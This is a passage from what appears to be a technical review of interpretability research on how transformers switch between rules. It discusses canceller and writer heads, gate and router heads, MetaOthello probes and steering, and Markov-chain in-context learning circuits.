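| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Value only | 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total | 180 | 90 |

For ambiguous tasks, the query-key path contributed in 146 of 180 cases and the value path in 56. The two contributions always sum to the total gain because the formula divides any interaction equally between them. Testing whether better values help more when attention is also better would require the interaction contrast of the four accuracies, since the two contributions cannot show this.

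The last token's query already reflects the task. In one ambiguous task, the function vector's accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.19 when the query came from a prompt with examples of an unrelated task, and to 0.39 when it came from a prompt with a different new input. Replacing all the examples changes more tokens than replacing one input, which could explain part of the difference but not all of it, because the new input mattered more in tasks about capitalising words.

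These experiments show that attention helps build the context variable, but not that it applies the variable to an input. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the later layers that use the function vector work nonlinearly. Other heads may estimate the rule differently, including induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of a token and read what followed.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

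Where an attention head attends does not show whether it helps the model. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) tested three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw four pairs of digits labelled A or B and had to label a fifth pair. A meant that the first digit exceeded 3 under one rule, and that the sum exceeded 7 under another. The pair 6, 1 is a rule conflict because it is A under the first rule and B under the second. Another family of rules labelled pairs by whether their sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

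The study first selected heads whose outputs depended on the example labels. It then compared prompts that had the same final pair but different rules, and measured each head's direct effect on the output preference for the right label. It classed heads that supported the right label as writers and heads that opposed it as cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, it made 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, with some heads counted under both families.

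On 500 new prompts per combination, setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and removing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In the smallest model, on the first family of rules, removing the writers reduced the right label's log-probability advantage by 0.25, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups together had almost no effect, so an experimenter who tested only the combined group would have concluded that these heads did not matter.

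Cancellers paid less attention than writers to the example labels and more to the punctuation at the start of the answer format. For 20 of the 27 cancellers, most of the effect on the answer still came from the examples and the new pair, so this difference in attention doesn't show that they were partly switched off. For the strongest canceller in each combination, shuffling the values between positions while keeping the attention weights fixed removed 52% to 83% of its opposition. The opposition depends on which contents the head combines with which weights, so a map of its attention alone would be misleading.

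The heads' roles also depend on the task. In the smallest model, a group of heads that acted as cancellers in the first family of rules supported the right answer when the task was to give antonyms. The study does not establish whether these heads read from different places in the new task or copy different information from similar places.

This is limited evidence about rule switching because the models barely followed the rules, choosing between two labels with only 54.6% to 60.8% accuracy before any intervention. The accuracy result also depends partly on the method. Replacing the writers' outputs with their averages, instead of zero, raised accuracy on the divisibility rules in all three models.

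### Gate heads and router heads

Some heads may control whether a model gives a certain kind of answer, while others control which answer it gives. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports such a division in a task about the model's own activations. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and its text is the same in every run. In some runs, the researchers add a vector for a concept to the residual stream at one of the words. The model has to name that word's label, or answer "none" if no vector was added.

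On the 100 test concepts, drawn from those that worked best in earlier trials, Qwen3-4B named the right position 54% of the time, LLaMA-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. Random vectors of the same length gave 0.8%, 6.7% and 0%, so the models were not responding merely to the size of the disturbance. Replacing a listed word with the concept's name, without changing the activations, also gave low scores.

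Zou and colleagues trained a selection procedure to find the 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, whose outputs most affected whether the model reported a position. They copied these heads' outputs from a run without an added vector into a run with an added vector. This raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in LLaMA and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. On validation data, random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

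One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, had the largest individual effects on whether the model named the right position. To test them, the researchers added a vector at one word but forced the router heads to read from just after another. On average, the model named the other word's position in 63% of runs in Qwen, 70% in LLaMA and 36% in Gemma, and the position of the added vector in 2%, 4% and 28%. The intervention changed the heads' attention weights but not their values, so the values after each word must already have contained information about its position. This resembles the attention solution to the two-rule task, in which the candidate answers are already present and the query-key path selects between them.

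The researchers then patched both groups of heads together. The table shows how often the models reported any position, right or wrong, in a run without an added vector. "Patched" means that the heads' outputs came from a run with an added vector. The last column is the interaction contrast, calculated from the other four columns.

| Model | Neither patched | Router patched | Gate patched | Both patched | Contrast |
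|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 14.1% | 36.2% | 50.3% | 10.6 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.2% | 42.7% | 67.7% | 73.7% | 0.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 9.8% | 42.7% | 61.7% | 21.4 points |

In LLaMA, the two effects add. In Qwen and Gemma, patching the router heads has a larger effect when the gate heads are also patched. But an interaction between percentages can appear even if the effects on the underlying scores add, because the same change in score moves a percentage less when it is close to 0 or 100. In log-odds, the contrasts are 0.25 in Qwen, 0.06 in LLaMA and 1.02 in Gemma. The first column comes from only 180 prompts per model, and the uncertainty from that small sample alone is enough to make Qwen's contrast indistinguishable from zero.

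When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with the vector at one word and the router heads' outputs came from a run with it at another, the models named the word from the router run 38% to 40% of the time and the word from the gate run 3% to 5% of the time. This is good evidence that the two groups of heads have different roles, but it does not prove that one multiplies the other. The gate heads could be an additive switch that lowers the score of "none" by a fixed amount, while the router heads raise the score of one position. The model would still name a position only when both effects were large enough. Measuring the interaction contrast on the answer scores for each prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

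Zou and colleagues also examined how the added vector affects the gate heads. They split the change in a head's output into two parts:

Δo = (new weights × change in values) + (change in weights × old values)

They split the change in each score the same way, into the new query times the change in the key, plus the change in the query times the old key. In every model, removing the part that contained the change in the values or keys reduced accuracy more than removing the other part. However, this split assigns the whole interaction to the values and keys, because it multiplies their changes by the new weights and the new query. Multiplying them by the old weights and the old query instead would move the interaction to the other part.

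### Explaining the attention pattern itself

Many methods for tracing how features affect one another treat the attention pattern as fixed. According to Friedman and colleagues, these methods explain how features interact given a particular prompt's attention pattern, but not how lower-layer features produced that pattern.

In the attention solution to the two-rule task, this omission hides the context completely. Fixing the pattern at c = +1 makes the output 0.982x − 0.018x, or 0.96x, which does not contain c, so the trace assigns the whole output to x. A second trace at c = −1 shows that the head read the other position, but it does not identify the feature that moved its attention. Freezing a pattern can still help test whether a behaviour depends on changes in attention.

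Decomposing the scores into pairs of features restores the missing step. For the two-rule head, the relevant pair is the context in the query and the position marker in the key. With b = 2, under the standard rule this pair contributes +2 to the score of the position that holds x, and under the swapped rule it contributes −2. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add explanations of this kind to attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead divides the score between pairs of components of the model's weights, so researchers can view each pair's contribution across a prompt. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small subspaces in which query and key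 features align to produce high scores.

The number of feature pairs is a practical obstacle. Friedman and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, or about 604 million pairs for each head. For each output feature, they kept the 100 key features that would raise it most if the head copied them, and the 100 query features that attend most strongly to each of those key features. About 100 simple rules of the form "this key feature followed by this query feature" described most output features well, but the descriptions were less accurate in later layers.

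This shortcut assumes that the head copies the same feature that attracts its attention. In the two-rule head, the position marker attracts attention, but the head copies x. A search that started from the copied content could miss the marker and therefore the switch. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and give the example of a head that finds a word by its position and copies its meaning.

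Estimating effects from derivatives can also fail, even if the method differentiates through softmax. The more decisively a head selects by context, the less its output changes when the context changes slightly. At c = +1 and b = 2, the slope of x·tanh(b·c) with respect to c is only 0.14x, because almost all the attention is already on one position. Extending that slope to c = −1 predicts a fall of 0.28x, but the output falls by 1.93x.

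## A model trained on two versions of Othello

Most of the experiments described so far used language models, whose training data is too varied for anyone to calculate how strongly a model should favour one rule over another. Chawla and colleagues avoided this problem in their MetaOthello project by training small transformers on board games. A program generates every game, so the researchers know the board after each move, the legal moves under each set of rules, and the probability that a list of moves was generated under one set of rules or the other.

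### The games

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Chawla and colleagues call this standard game Classic and compare it with three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two end discs of each trapped line change colour.
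- In DelFlank, trapped discs leave the board. The starting position is also different, and the legality of a move depends on the neighbouring squares.
- In Iago, the rules are those of Classic, but a fixed scrambling of the tokens changes which square each one stands for.

Suppose a row has white discs on squares b, c and d and a black disc on e, and Black plays on a.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
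| Before the move | empty | white | white | white | black |
| Classic | black | black | black | black | black |
| NoMidFlip | black | black | white | black | black |
| DelFlank | black | empty | empty | empty | black |

Classic and NoMidFlip give different boards only when a trapped line has at least three discs, because a shorter line has no middle discs. Two games can therefore have identical boards for several moves. Once the boards differ, the legal moves can differ too. If the square above c holds a black disc and the next square up is empty, White can play in the empty square under NoMidFlip, trapping the black disc against the white one on c. Under Classic the disc on c is black, so that column allows the move only if the unbroken black line running down through c ends at a white disc.

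### The models and the ideal prediction

Chawla and colleagues trained seven transformers, four on a single game each and three on Classic mixed with one of the variants. Every model has eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Each mixed model was trained on 20 million games of each of its two versions, with every move picked at random from the legal ones. The vocabulary contains the 64 squares, a pass and a padding token, so the input contains no label for the game.

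Some sequences of moves are legal in both games of a mixture. The researchers call them ambiguous, and even a perfect model can't be certain which rules apply to them. Its best prediction averages the two games. For a sequence s and a possible next move x, with C for Classic and N for NoMidFlip, it is

P(x | s) = P(C | s)·[x is legal in C]/n_C + P(N | s)·[x is legal in N]/n_N

where n_C and n_N are the numbers of legal moves in each game, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false.

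P(C | s) and P(N | s) come from Bayes' rule, with each game starting at probability ½. A random player chooses each of n legal moves with probability 1/n, so every move played multiplies a game's likelihood by 1/n, and the game with fewer legal moves becomes more probable. Suppose the two games had the same number of legal moves on every turn except one, when Classic had 10 and NoMidFlip had 8. The odds are then 1/10 to 1/8, which makes Classic 44% probable and NoMidFlip 56%. If the next turn again has 10 and 8 legal moves, the ideal probability is 4.4% for a move that is legal only in Classic, 6.9% for one legal only in NoMidFlip, and 11.4% for one legal in both.

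The context variable in these models is therefore a probability that changes during the game, instead of the fixed +1 or −1 of the two-rule task. It still has to interact with the input. A higher probability of Classic should favour the moves that only Classic allows. Those squares differ from board to board, but an additive switch would favour the same ones every time.

To score a model, the researchers compare its predictions Q with the ideal ones P and with an equal guess over all tokens, U:

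α = 1 − D(P‖Q)/D(P‖U)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. α is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for guessing, and negative for a model that gives high probability to wrong moves.

### One board for both games

A mixed model could contain two separate networks, one for each game. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes to label each square as empty, the mover's, or the opponent's. These labels had settled the dispute over the original Othello-GPT. They trained one set of probes on Classic games and another on games of the second variant. They then used the probes' directions to change the owner of a disc in the residual stream and checked whether the model predicted the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Directions from one game's probes worked almost as well in the other game as that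 game's own directions.

This is good causal evidence that the later layers read both games' boards in much the same way, though the two games' directions are not identical. In the Classic–NoMidFlip model, the directions for "empty" are nearly the same, which makes sense because an occupied square never becomes empty again in either game. The directions for ownership differ most on the squares whose owner is most likely to differ between the games. The probability of such a difference accounts for 35% of the variation between squares in how similar the two games' directions are at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at the last layer.

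In the first version of the paper, the researchers found it puzzling that edits are interchangeable between the games, yet the model still distinguishes the games on ambiguous sequences. They suggested that nonlinear mechanisms might explain this, but a linear explanation is also possible. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, an edit along the first changes a reading along the second by 90% as much as it changes a reading along the first, so the edits look interchangeable. But the second direction still has a component perpendicular to the first, with 44% of the second direction's length, and the model could encode the difference between the games in that component.

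Linear probes may also describe the board incompletely. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a model trained on ordinary Othello. Linear probes for this model have 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. The researchers replaced these with one vector per square, one vector per label, and a learned map that combines the two. This probe matched the 99% accuracy of the linear probes with 57.5% as many parameters, and its parameters almost exactly reproduced the directions that the linear probes had learned independently. Edits based on either kind of probe changed the predicted moves with almost no errors. A successful edit therefore can't show whether a model stores each square separately or uses a common code for squares and owners, and neither can the overlap between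 games in MetaOthello.

### A rotation between two labellings

Iago tests whether the shared board depends on the tokens. An earlier study, *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024), suggests that it might. The study trained transformers on one set of rules written in several vocabularies. When two vocabularies had no tokens in common, a probe trained on one identified only 53% of squares correctly in the other. Four shared tokens raised this to 97%. Even with this shared board, further training in one vocabulary did not improve the model's play in the other.

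If a probe trained on one game fails on the other, the model may represent the two games' boards in unrelated ways, or it may use the same representation in two orientations. In the Classic–Iago model, Chawla and colleagues found a single rotation of the residual stream that turns Classic's board representation into Iago's, and the same rotation works across layers. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the two representations have the same geometry.

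To test whether the rotation has a causal effect, they gave the model a game in Classic's tokens, rotated the residual stream at one layer, and let the remaining layers finish. After a rotation at any of layers 1 to 7, the model predicted Iago's tokens almost as well as it does in a normal Iago game, however long the game had lasted. A rotation at layer 8 worked well for the first prediction but worse as the game went on. The researchers' explanation is that no layers follow layer 8, so a rotation there can only translate the output, while an earlier rotation lets the remaining layers compute in Iago's labelling.

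This result is more convincing than a comparison of probes because the model uses the rotated activations. But the rotation relates two labellings of the same board under the same rules, so it cannot explain how a model computes whether a middle disc should change colour.

### The switch between Classic and NoMidFlip

For that decision, the researchers identify a small circuit in the middle layers of the Classic–NoMidFlip model:

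1. The layer-4 MLP writes to the squares where the games disagree. How strongly it writes to a square has a correlation of 0.975 with the probability of disagreement there.
2. Head 5 in layer 5 routes this signal onwards.
3. The layer-5 MLP processes the result.

To measure how much each part matters, the researchers ablated it, which means removing its contribution and letting the rest of the model run. The effect was −3.97 for the layer-4 MLP, −1.77 for head 5 and −1.16 for the layer-5 MLP, where a negative number means that the switch works less well without the part. These effects can't be added up as separate contributions, because removing the layer-4 MLP also deprives head 5 and the layer-5 MLP of the signal they normally receive, so its effect includes some of theirs. Some of the damage from removing a whole MLP layer may also come from losing its other functions.

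Steering gives more specific evidence. Without steering, Classic's share of the prediction on an ambiguous opening was 0.48. Steering head 5 in one direction raised the share to 0.68, and steering it in the other lowered it to 0.01. The same intervention on a control head left the share flat, so steering does not have this effect on every head.

Steering lowers the share much more than it raises it, with a fall of 0.47 against a rise of 0.20. The log-odds fall by about 4.5 and rise by 0.8. The head can thus almost eliminate Classic's moves but can only moderately favour them. If the two pushes were equally strong, a switch that added a fixed amount to the scores of one game's moves would have shifted the log-odds equally in both directions. The unequal shifts would then mean that some later step responds nonlinearly, though layer normalisation or a threshold in an MLP neuron could do that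 without multiplying the game signal by the board.

The researchers trained each model with only one random seed, and every model used the same architecture and an even mixture of two games. With another training run, the switch might end up in a different head or be spread over several, much as Traylor and colleagues' working-memory models differed with their starting weights.

### What changed after the first version

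The abstract of the paper's first version gave a broader account of where the switch happens: early layers ignore which game is being played, a middle layer identifies it, and later layers specialise. Chawla and colleagues' revised abstract instead attributes the resolution of conflicts to "a localized mechanism we identify and steer".

The evidence for the three stages came from probes trained to predict the probability, by Bayes' rule, that a sequence came from Classic. A baseline probe used only the moves and their order. Probes on layers 1 to 4 did no better than the baseline, while those on layers 5 to 8 came within about 10 percentage points of the correct probability. When a move made NoMidFlip impossible, the probes on layers 5 and 6 detected the change most reliably, but they were less reliable in longer games.

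The researchers also built a steering vector from these probes and added it to the whole residual stream. Adding it at layer 5 made moves consistent with NoMidFlip clearly more likely, but adding it at layers 1 to 4 or 6 to 8 had little effect. This result does not show which components respond, because a vector added to the stream reaches every subsequent head and MLP. The later circuit analysis agrees with the steering result to within about a layer and also identifies the components involved.

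One part of the three-stage account does not fit all of the first version's results. In the model trained on Classic and DelFlank, the effective place to intervene was near the start of the network.

### Classic and DelFlank

DelFlank usually offers more legal moves than Classic, so any particular sequence is less likely to come from it. If it offered three times as many on each turn, five moves would make Classic 243 times as probable. The researchers estimate that out of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 are still legal under Classic after five moves and about 19 after ten, and they expect at most one beyond twelve. On longer ambiguous sequences, the best prediction is Classic's, and tracking DelFlank's board would barely improve the model's predictions on the training data.

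The probes suggest that the model does not represent both boards when a sequence is ambiguous. At layer 5, the Classic probes predict the Classic board from ambiguous sequences with about 99% accuracy. The DelFlank probes predict the DelFlank board with only about 67% accuracy, though they are accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. The 67% is weak evidence of a second board, because the two boards agree on some squares, and a probe that predicted only the Classic board would get those squares right.

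Steering towards DelFlank at layer 5 had essentially no effect. At layers 2 and 3, it achieved about 75% of the possible improvement in α for DelFlank's moves early in the game, but this fell to about 30% by move 30. Steering at early layers also changed how the model represented the board at later layers. Steering at layer 1 raised the accuracy of DelFlank's probes at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, and steering at layer 2 raised it to 75.8%. The layer numbers are uncertain by about one, because a caption in the paper's first version gives layers 1 and 2 as the best places to change the moves, while the text gives 2 and 3.

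The two mixtures therefore seem to switch in different ways. The researchers describe the NoMidFlip case as reweighting, in which the model keeps information about both boards and the middle layers determine how much each contributes to the prediction. This fits the finding that steering at layer 5 changed the moves but hardly changed how accurately NoMidFlip's probes could read its board afterwards. The researchers describe the DelFlank case as selection, in which the early layers select one game and later layers build only that game's board, so by layer 5 there is no second board to reweight.

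| | Classic and NoMidFlip | Classic and DelFlank |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sequences in training | Common | Very rare after about ten moves |
| Where steering works | Layer 5 | Layers 2 and 3 |
| Effect of steering on the later board | Negligible | Moves it towards DelFlank's |
| Researchers' description | Reweighting | Selection |

Anyone who searched only layer 5 would have concluded that the DelFlank model has no switch that steering can reach. It is less clear why the two mixtures differ. Chawla and colleagues emphasise how rarely DelFlank games stay ambiguous, but DelFlank also differs from Classic in its starting position, its test for legal moves and its treatment of trapped discs. Any of these might favour an early decision. A third mixture, with NoMidFlip's rules but few ambiguous sequences, would separate the effect of ambiguity from the effects of the rules. The failure at layer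 5 also involved only one steering vector, and a different vector might have worked.

### Addition or multiplication

The NoMidFlip circuit is one of the best-localised examples of rule switching in a transformer, but its location does not settle how it combines the game with the board. Consider a single square. Let m_C be its owner under Classic and m_N its owner under NoMidFlip, with +1 for the mover and −1 for the opponent, and let w be the probability of Classic. The average owner is

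w·m_C + (1 − w)·m_N = (m_C + m_N)/2 + (w − ½)(m_C − m_N)

The last term is zero wherever the games agree. Where they disagree, it multiplies the game signal by the board state. If w is 0.9, the term is +0.8 when the disc belongs to the mover in Classic and −0.8 when it belongs to the opponent.

The layer-4 MLP writes mostly to disputed squares, as it would if it computed this term. But the correlation of 0.975 uses the probability of disagreement averaged over many ambiguous sequences. A layer that made a fixed contribution to each square, larger on squares where disagreement is common, would produce the same correlation without responding to the current board.

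Adding a fixed vector could not produce the whole correction, because ownership depends on whose turn it is and the correction's sign has to reverse each turn. Some part of the model must combine the game signal with the turn or the board nonlinearly. The layer-4 MLP may do this, or it may pass on separate signals for the layer-5 MLP to combine. The ablations are compatible with both possibilities, and the published checkpoints would allow a direct test.

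Head 5's role is also unclear. The game signal might change its queries or keys, so that it reads from a different earlier move, such as the one where the boards first diverged. Or the head might read from the same moves under both rules and only copy a decision that the layer-4 MLP has already computed. Ablation and steering change the head's whole contribution, so neither separates its query-key path from its value path.

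*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarizes earlier work on individual neurons in models trained only on ordinary Othello. That work described each MLP neuron by the board positions that activate it and found that neurons for the trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. Cao, Hindupur and Ba could also tell legal from illegal moves with linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5.

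The MetaOthello switch happens at about that depth, so the layer-5 MLP may contain the usual neurons for finding legal moves and need no special part for switching. Once earlier components had changed the owner of a disputed disc, those neurons would find different moves by the same rule. In the first version, steering changed the moves but barely changed linear probes' readings of NoMidFlip's board, which is evidence against the simplest form of this idea. But the probes were trained to recover the board, so they could miss a change in how strongly that board influences the next move.

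## Recognising a known rule or working it out from the prompt

The MetaOthello models learned both of their games in training, so they only have to recognise which game a list of moves comes from. A transformer can also follow a rule it has not seen in training, by estimating the rule from the sequence. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy found that small transformers use different circuits for these two tasks, and that the variety of the training data largely determines which circuit develops.

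They used Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The rule is a transition matrix, which lists these probabilities. Suppose there are two states, +1 and −1. One chain repeats the current state 90% of the time, and another changes state 90% of the time. If x is the current state and c is +1 for the repeating chain and −1 for the changing one, the more likely next state is x·c. This is the two-rule task, except that no single token gives the context, so the model has to infer it from the whole sequence.

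### Four strategies

The real task has ten states. Before training, Gibson and colleagues drew K transition matrices at random and kept them fixed. Each training sequence, up to 256 states long, was generated from one of these K matrices, with no label to identify which one. The transformer had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced this task and found that four strategies describe how trained models behave. Gibson and colleagues call a strategy "Gen" if it generalises to new chains and "Mem" if it relies on memorised ones. The number in each name shows whether the strategy counts single states or pairs of neighbouring states.

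| Strategy | What it counts | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Single states | The most frequent states, whatever the current state is |
| 2-Gen | Pairs | The states that most often followed the current one |
| 1-Mem | Single states | A blend of the stored chains that fit these counts |
| 2-Mem | Pairs | A blend of the stored chains that fit these counts |

Suppose a sequence has 100 states, 12 of which are state 7. The current state has occurred ten times before, and state 7 followed it four of those times. 1-Gen gives state 7 a probability of (12 + 1)/(100 + 10) = 0.12, while 2-Gen gives it (4 + 1)/(10 + 10) = 0.25. The added constants keep the probabilities away from zero when counts are small.

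The memorising strategies use Bayes' rule, like the ideal prediction in MetaOthello:

P(next | sequence) = Σₖ P(chain k | sequence)·Tₖ(next | current)

where Tₖ is the stored matrix of chain k. This takes much less evidence than estimating a matrix from nothing. With 128 chains, 2-Mem comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, and 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to become comparable. On a new chain, however, 2-Mem can only blend matrices that are all wrong.

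Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart using only the model's inputs and outputs. The first was to shuffle a sequence, which preserves the count of each state but destroys the pairs, so it mainly disrupts the strategies that use pairs. The second, which detects memorising, was to give the model a sequence from a new chain and check whether its predictions were closer to the training matrices than to a new random set of matrices.

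### Tracing the connections

To find the circuit behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues treated the route from each component to each later component as a separate connection. Counting queries, keys and values separately gave 23 connections. They ran the model on 512 sequences, replaced the vector on one connection with its average over those sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections whose normalised effect exceeded 0.25.

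Cutting one connection at a time can miss routes that substitute for one another. To check for this, the researchers cut all the discarded connections together, then tried adding and removing individual connections. This changed one or two connections in three of the four circuits.

### Matching earlier occurrences

The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical induction head, which Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, described in transformers trained on Markov chains. It works as follows:

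1. At each position, the first-layer head reads the previous state and adds it to the residual stream, so the position now holds a pair.
2. The second-layer head compares the current state, in its query, with the previous state stored at each earlier position, in the keys. It attends to the positions where they match, which are those just after earlier occurrences of the current state.
3. The value path copies the states at those positions and averages them, which gives the frequency of each possible next state.

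In the example with two states, let the attention score be b where the stored state matches the current one and −b where it doesn't. In a long sequence, about half the positions match, and the states there average 0.8cx, while the rest average −0.8cx. After softmax, the head's output is 0.8cx·tanh(b), which has the right sign for any positive b.

The circuit therefore switches between chains by comparing queries with keys. It doesn't need a context variable, because it never identifies the chain. It only looks up what followed the current state earlier in the prompt. Copying the second head's output into a run with a different current state would therefore transfer a prediction for the old state instead of a reusable rule.

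In the trained model, the pairs also pass through the first MLP on their way to the second head. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified transformer without MLP layers, and it learned the same strategy, which showed that this step isn't essential.

The simplified model also helps explain why induction heads appear suddenly. Edelman and colleagues found that models first predict from the frequencies of single states, then switch rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. The first head stores the previous state and the second head looks for it, and neither step is of much use without the other. To a first approximation, the improvement depends on the product of the strengths of these two steps, so training starts on a plateau. Weak correlations in the sequences slowly increase both strengths until softmax amplifies them and the error drops sharply.

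### Building a vector for the chain

The 2-Mem circuit has three parts, which Gibson and colleagues call an encoder, a pool and a decoder. As before, the first attention head brings in the previous state. The first MLP then turns each pair into a vector, λ. The second attention head spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these vectors, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state:

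φ = (1/n)·Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

Here sᵢ is the state at position i, and ψ stands for the second MLP and the output layer. The vector φ identifies the chain, much as a function vector identifies a task in a pretrained language model.

This circuit needs two nonlinear steps. In the example with two states, both chains visit each state half the time, so any weighted sum of sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ averages to about zero under either rule. The product sᵢ₋₁·sᵢ averages 0.8 in the repeating chain and −0.8 in the changing one. The first MLP has to compute something like this product before the attention head averages it. The second MLP then has to multiply that average, which is the context variable, by x. The attention between the two MLPs is almost uniform, so it selects very little.

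Patching supports this account. In a model trained on 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues copied the second attention head's output from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another. The model then applied the source chain's transition matrix to the receiving sequence's current state. Linear decoders suggest that φ encodes the probability of each stored chain rather than the pair frequencies, at least when K is small relative to the size of the residual stream. The context variable is then a set of probabilities, as in MetaOthello.

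The circuit diagram is less complete for larger K. With 32 chains, a few connections reproduce the model's predictions fairly well. With 64 or 128, reproducing them takes many more connections, although patching φ still changes which matrix the model uses.

Three attention measures help separate the strategies:

- The share of first-layer attention on the previous state is high for 2-Gen and 2-Mem and low for 1-Gen and 1-Mem.
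- The share of second-layer attention on states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state is high only for 2-Gen.
- The effective number of positions a head reads, calculated from the entropy of its weights, is large in the second layer for 2-Mem and smaller for 2-Gen.

None of these measures separates 1-Gen from 1-Mem. In both, the first layer averages over the sequence. The MLP layers in 1-Mem combine that average with the current state, while 1-Gen barely uses the current state.

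### How the number of chains decides the circuit

All models start with 1-Gen. When K is below about 94, they move to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. Above that, they jump to 2-Gen. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting weights. Of 64 models trained with K = 94, some formed an induction head early and others hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between circuits. An induction head takes about the same time to form whatever K is, but memorising takes longer as K grows. Whichever circuit improves first reduces the error that would have trained the other. They tested this by making the first layer learn to attend to the previous state ten times more slowly, which roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the true identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold.

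A second threshold, at roughly 7,000 chains, seems to come from limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, a model first learns 2-Gen and later gradually shifts to 2-Mem, which predicts the training chains better. Above the second threshold, it should keep 2-Gen however long it trains. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how long models take to start memorising. Extrapolating from the share of chains they memorise instead gives about 5,000. In a reduced version of the recognition circuit, removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the threshold to about a tenth, while the encoder's depth had little effect. This suggests that retrieving the right matrix is harder than identifying the chain.

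These numbers depend on the model and the task. Park and colleagues found that a model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before 2-Gen appeared. With only two states, 2-Gen almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

The thresholds describe which circuit develops in training, not whether a finished model switches between circuits from one prompt to the next. One model can also contain several strategies. Park and colleagues fitted each model's predictions almost perfectly with a weighted average of the four strategies, using the same weights for every sequence. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) similarly predicted models' behaviour in three settings from a Bayesian weighting of memorising and generalising strategies.

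Success on new chains doesn't prove that a model uses an induction head either. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second layer to attend evenly, which rules out an induction head, models still learned 2-Gen if their residual stream had about 100 or more dimensions, enough for φ to hold all the transition probabilities between ten states.

### Recognising a type of rule

Some tasks require a model to recognise a general type of rule and then work out the particular one. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) gave small transformers sequences of input-output pairs made from the numbers 0 to 15. In half the sequences, the rule was a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16. In the other half, it was an arbitrary one-to-one matching of inputs to outputs.

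By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rotation is 50% after one pair, 93.8% after two consistent pairs and 99.5% after three. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters tracked this probability with an average error of 0.04. When a later pair contradicted the rotation, the model's uncertainty jumped in a single step.

The result changed when the researchers gave the numbers new symbols in every sequence and put a key to the symbols at the start. No model recognised rotations, even with 316 million parameters. A transformer trained only to read the key reached 100% accuracy, but one trained to read the key and then add reached 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When the arbitrary symbols kept the same meaning in every sequence, recognition was almost perfect. So the models could read the key but couldn't learn to combine it with arithmetic.

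Recognition did work when the symbols changed but the rule concerned only relations between them. For matchings where b maps to a whenever a maps to b, the predictions' uncertainty was within 0.01 bits of the ideal. A model can detect such a rule just by checking whether a symbol has appeared before and what its partner was, which suits attention.

### Choosing between methods

A model could also adapt by changing its method of estimation. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, test this with a benchmark called RouteBench. Each prompt, or episode, contains 32 examples with numerical inputs and outputs, followed by a new input. Four standard methods, or solvers, suit different kinds of data:

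- Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the inputs and shrinks all the weights towards zero. It suits data in which many inputs matter a little.
- Lasso sets many weights to exactly zero and suits data in which only a few inputs matter.
- Huber regression limits the influence of outliers.
- The nearest-neighbour method averages the outputs of similar examples and suits rules that vary from region to region.

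Zhang and Ma trained transformers with 44 to 612 million parameters on a mixture of episodes, with no indication of which solver was best. They labelled each model answer with the solver whose answer was closest, and called this label the route.

They set three criteria for saying that a model chooses a method. The method should change when the data's statistics change but its format doesn't (structural necessity), and it should stay the same when only the format changes (nuisance invariance). Editing the activations should also change the method without making the answer much worse (causal editability).

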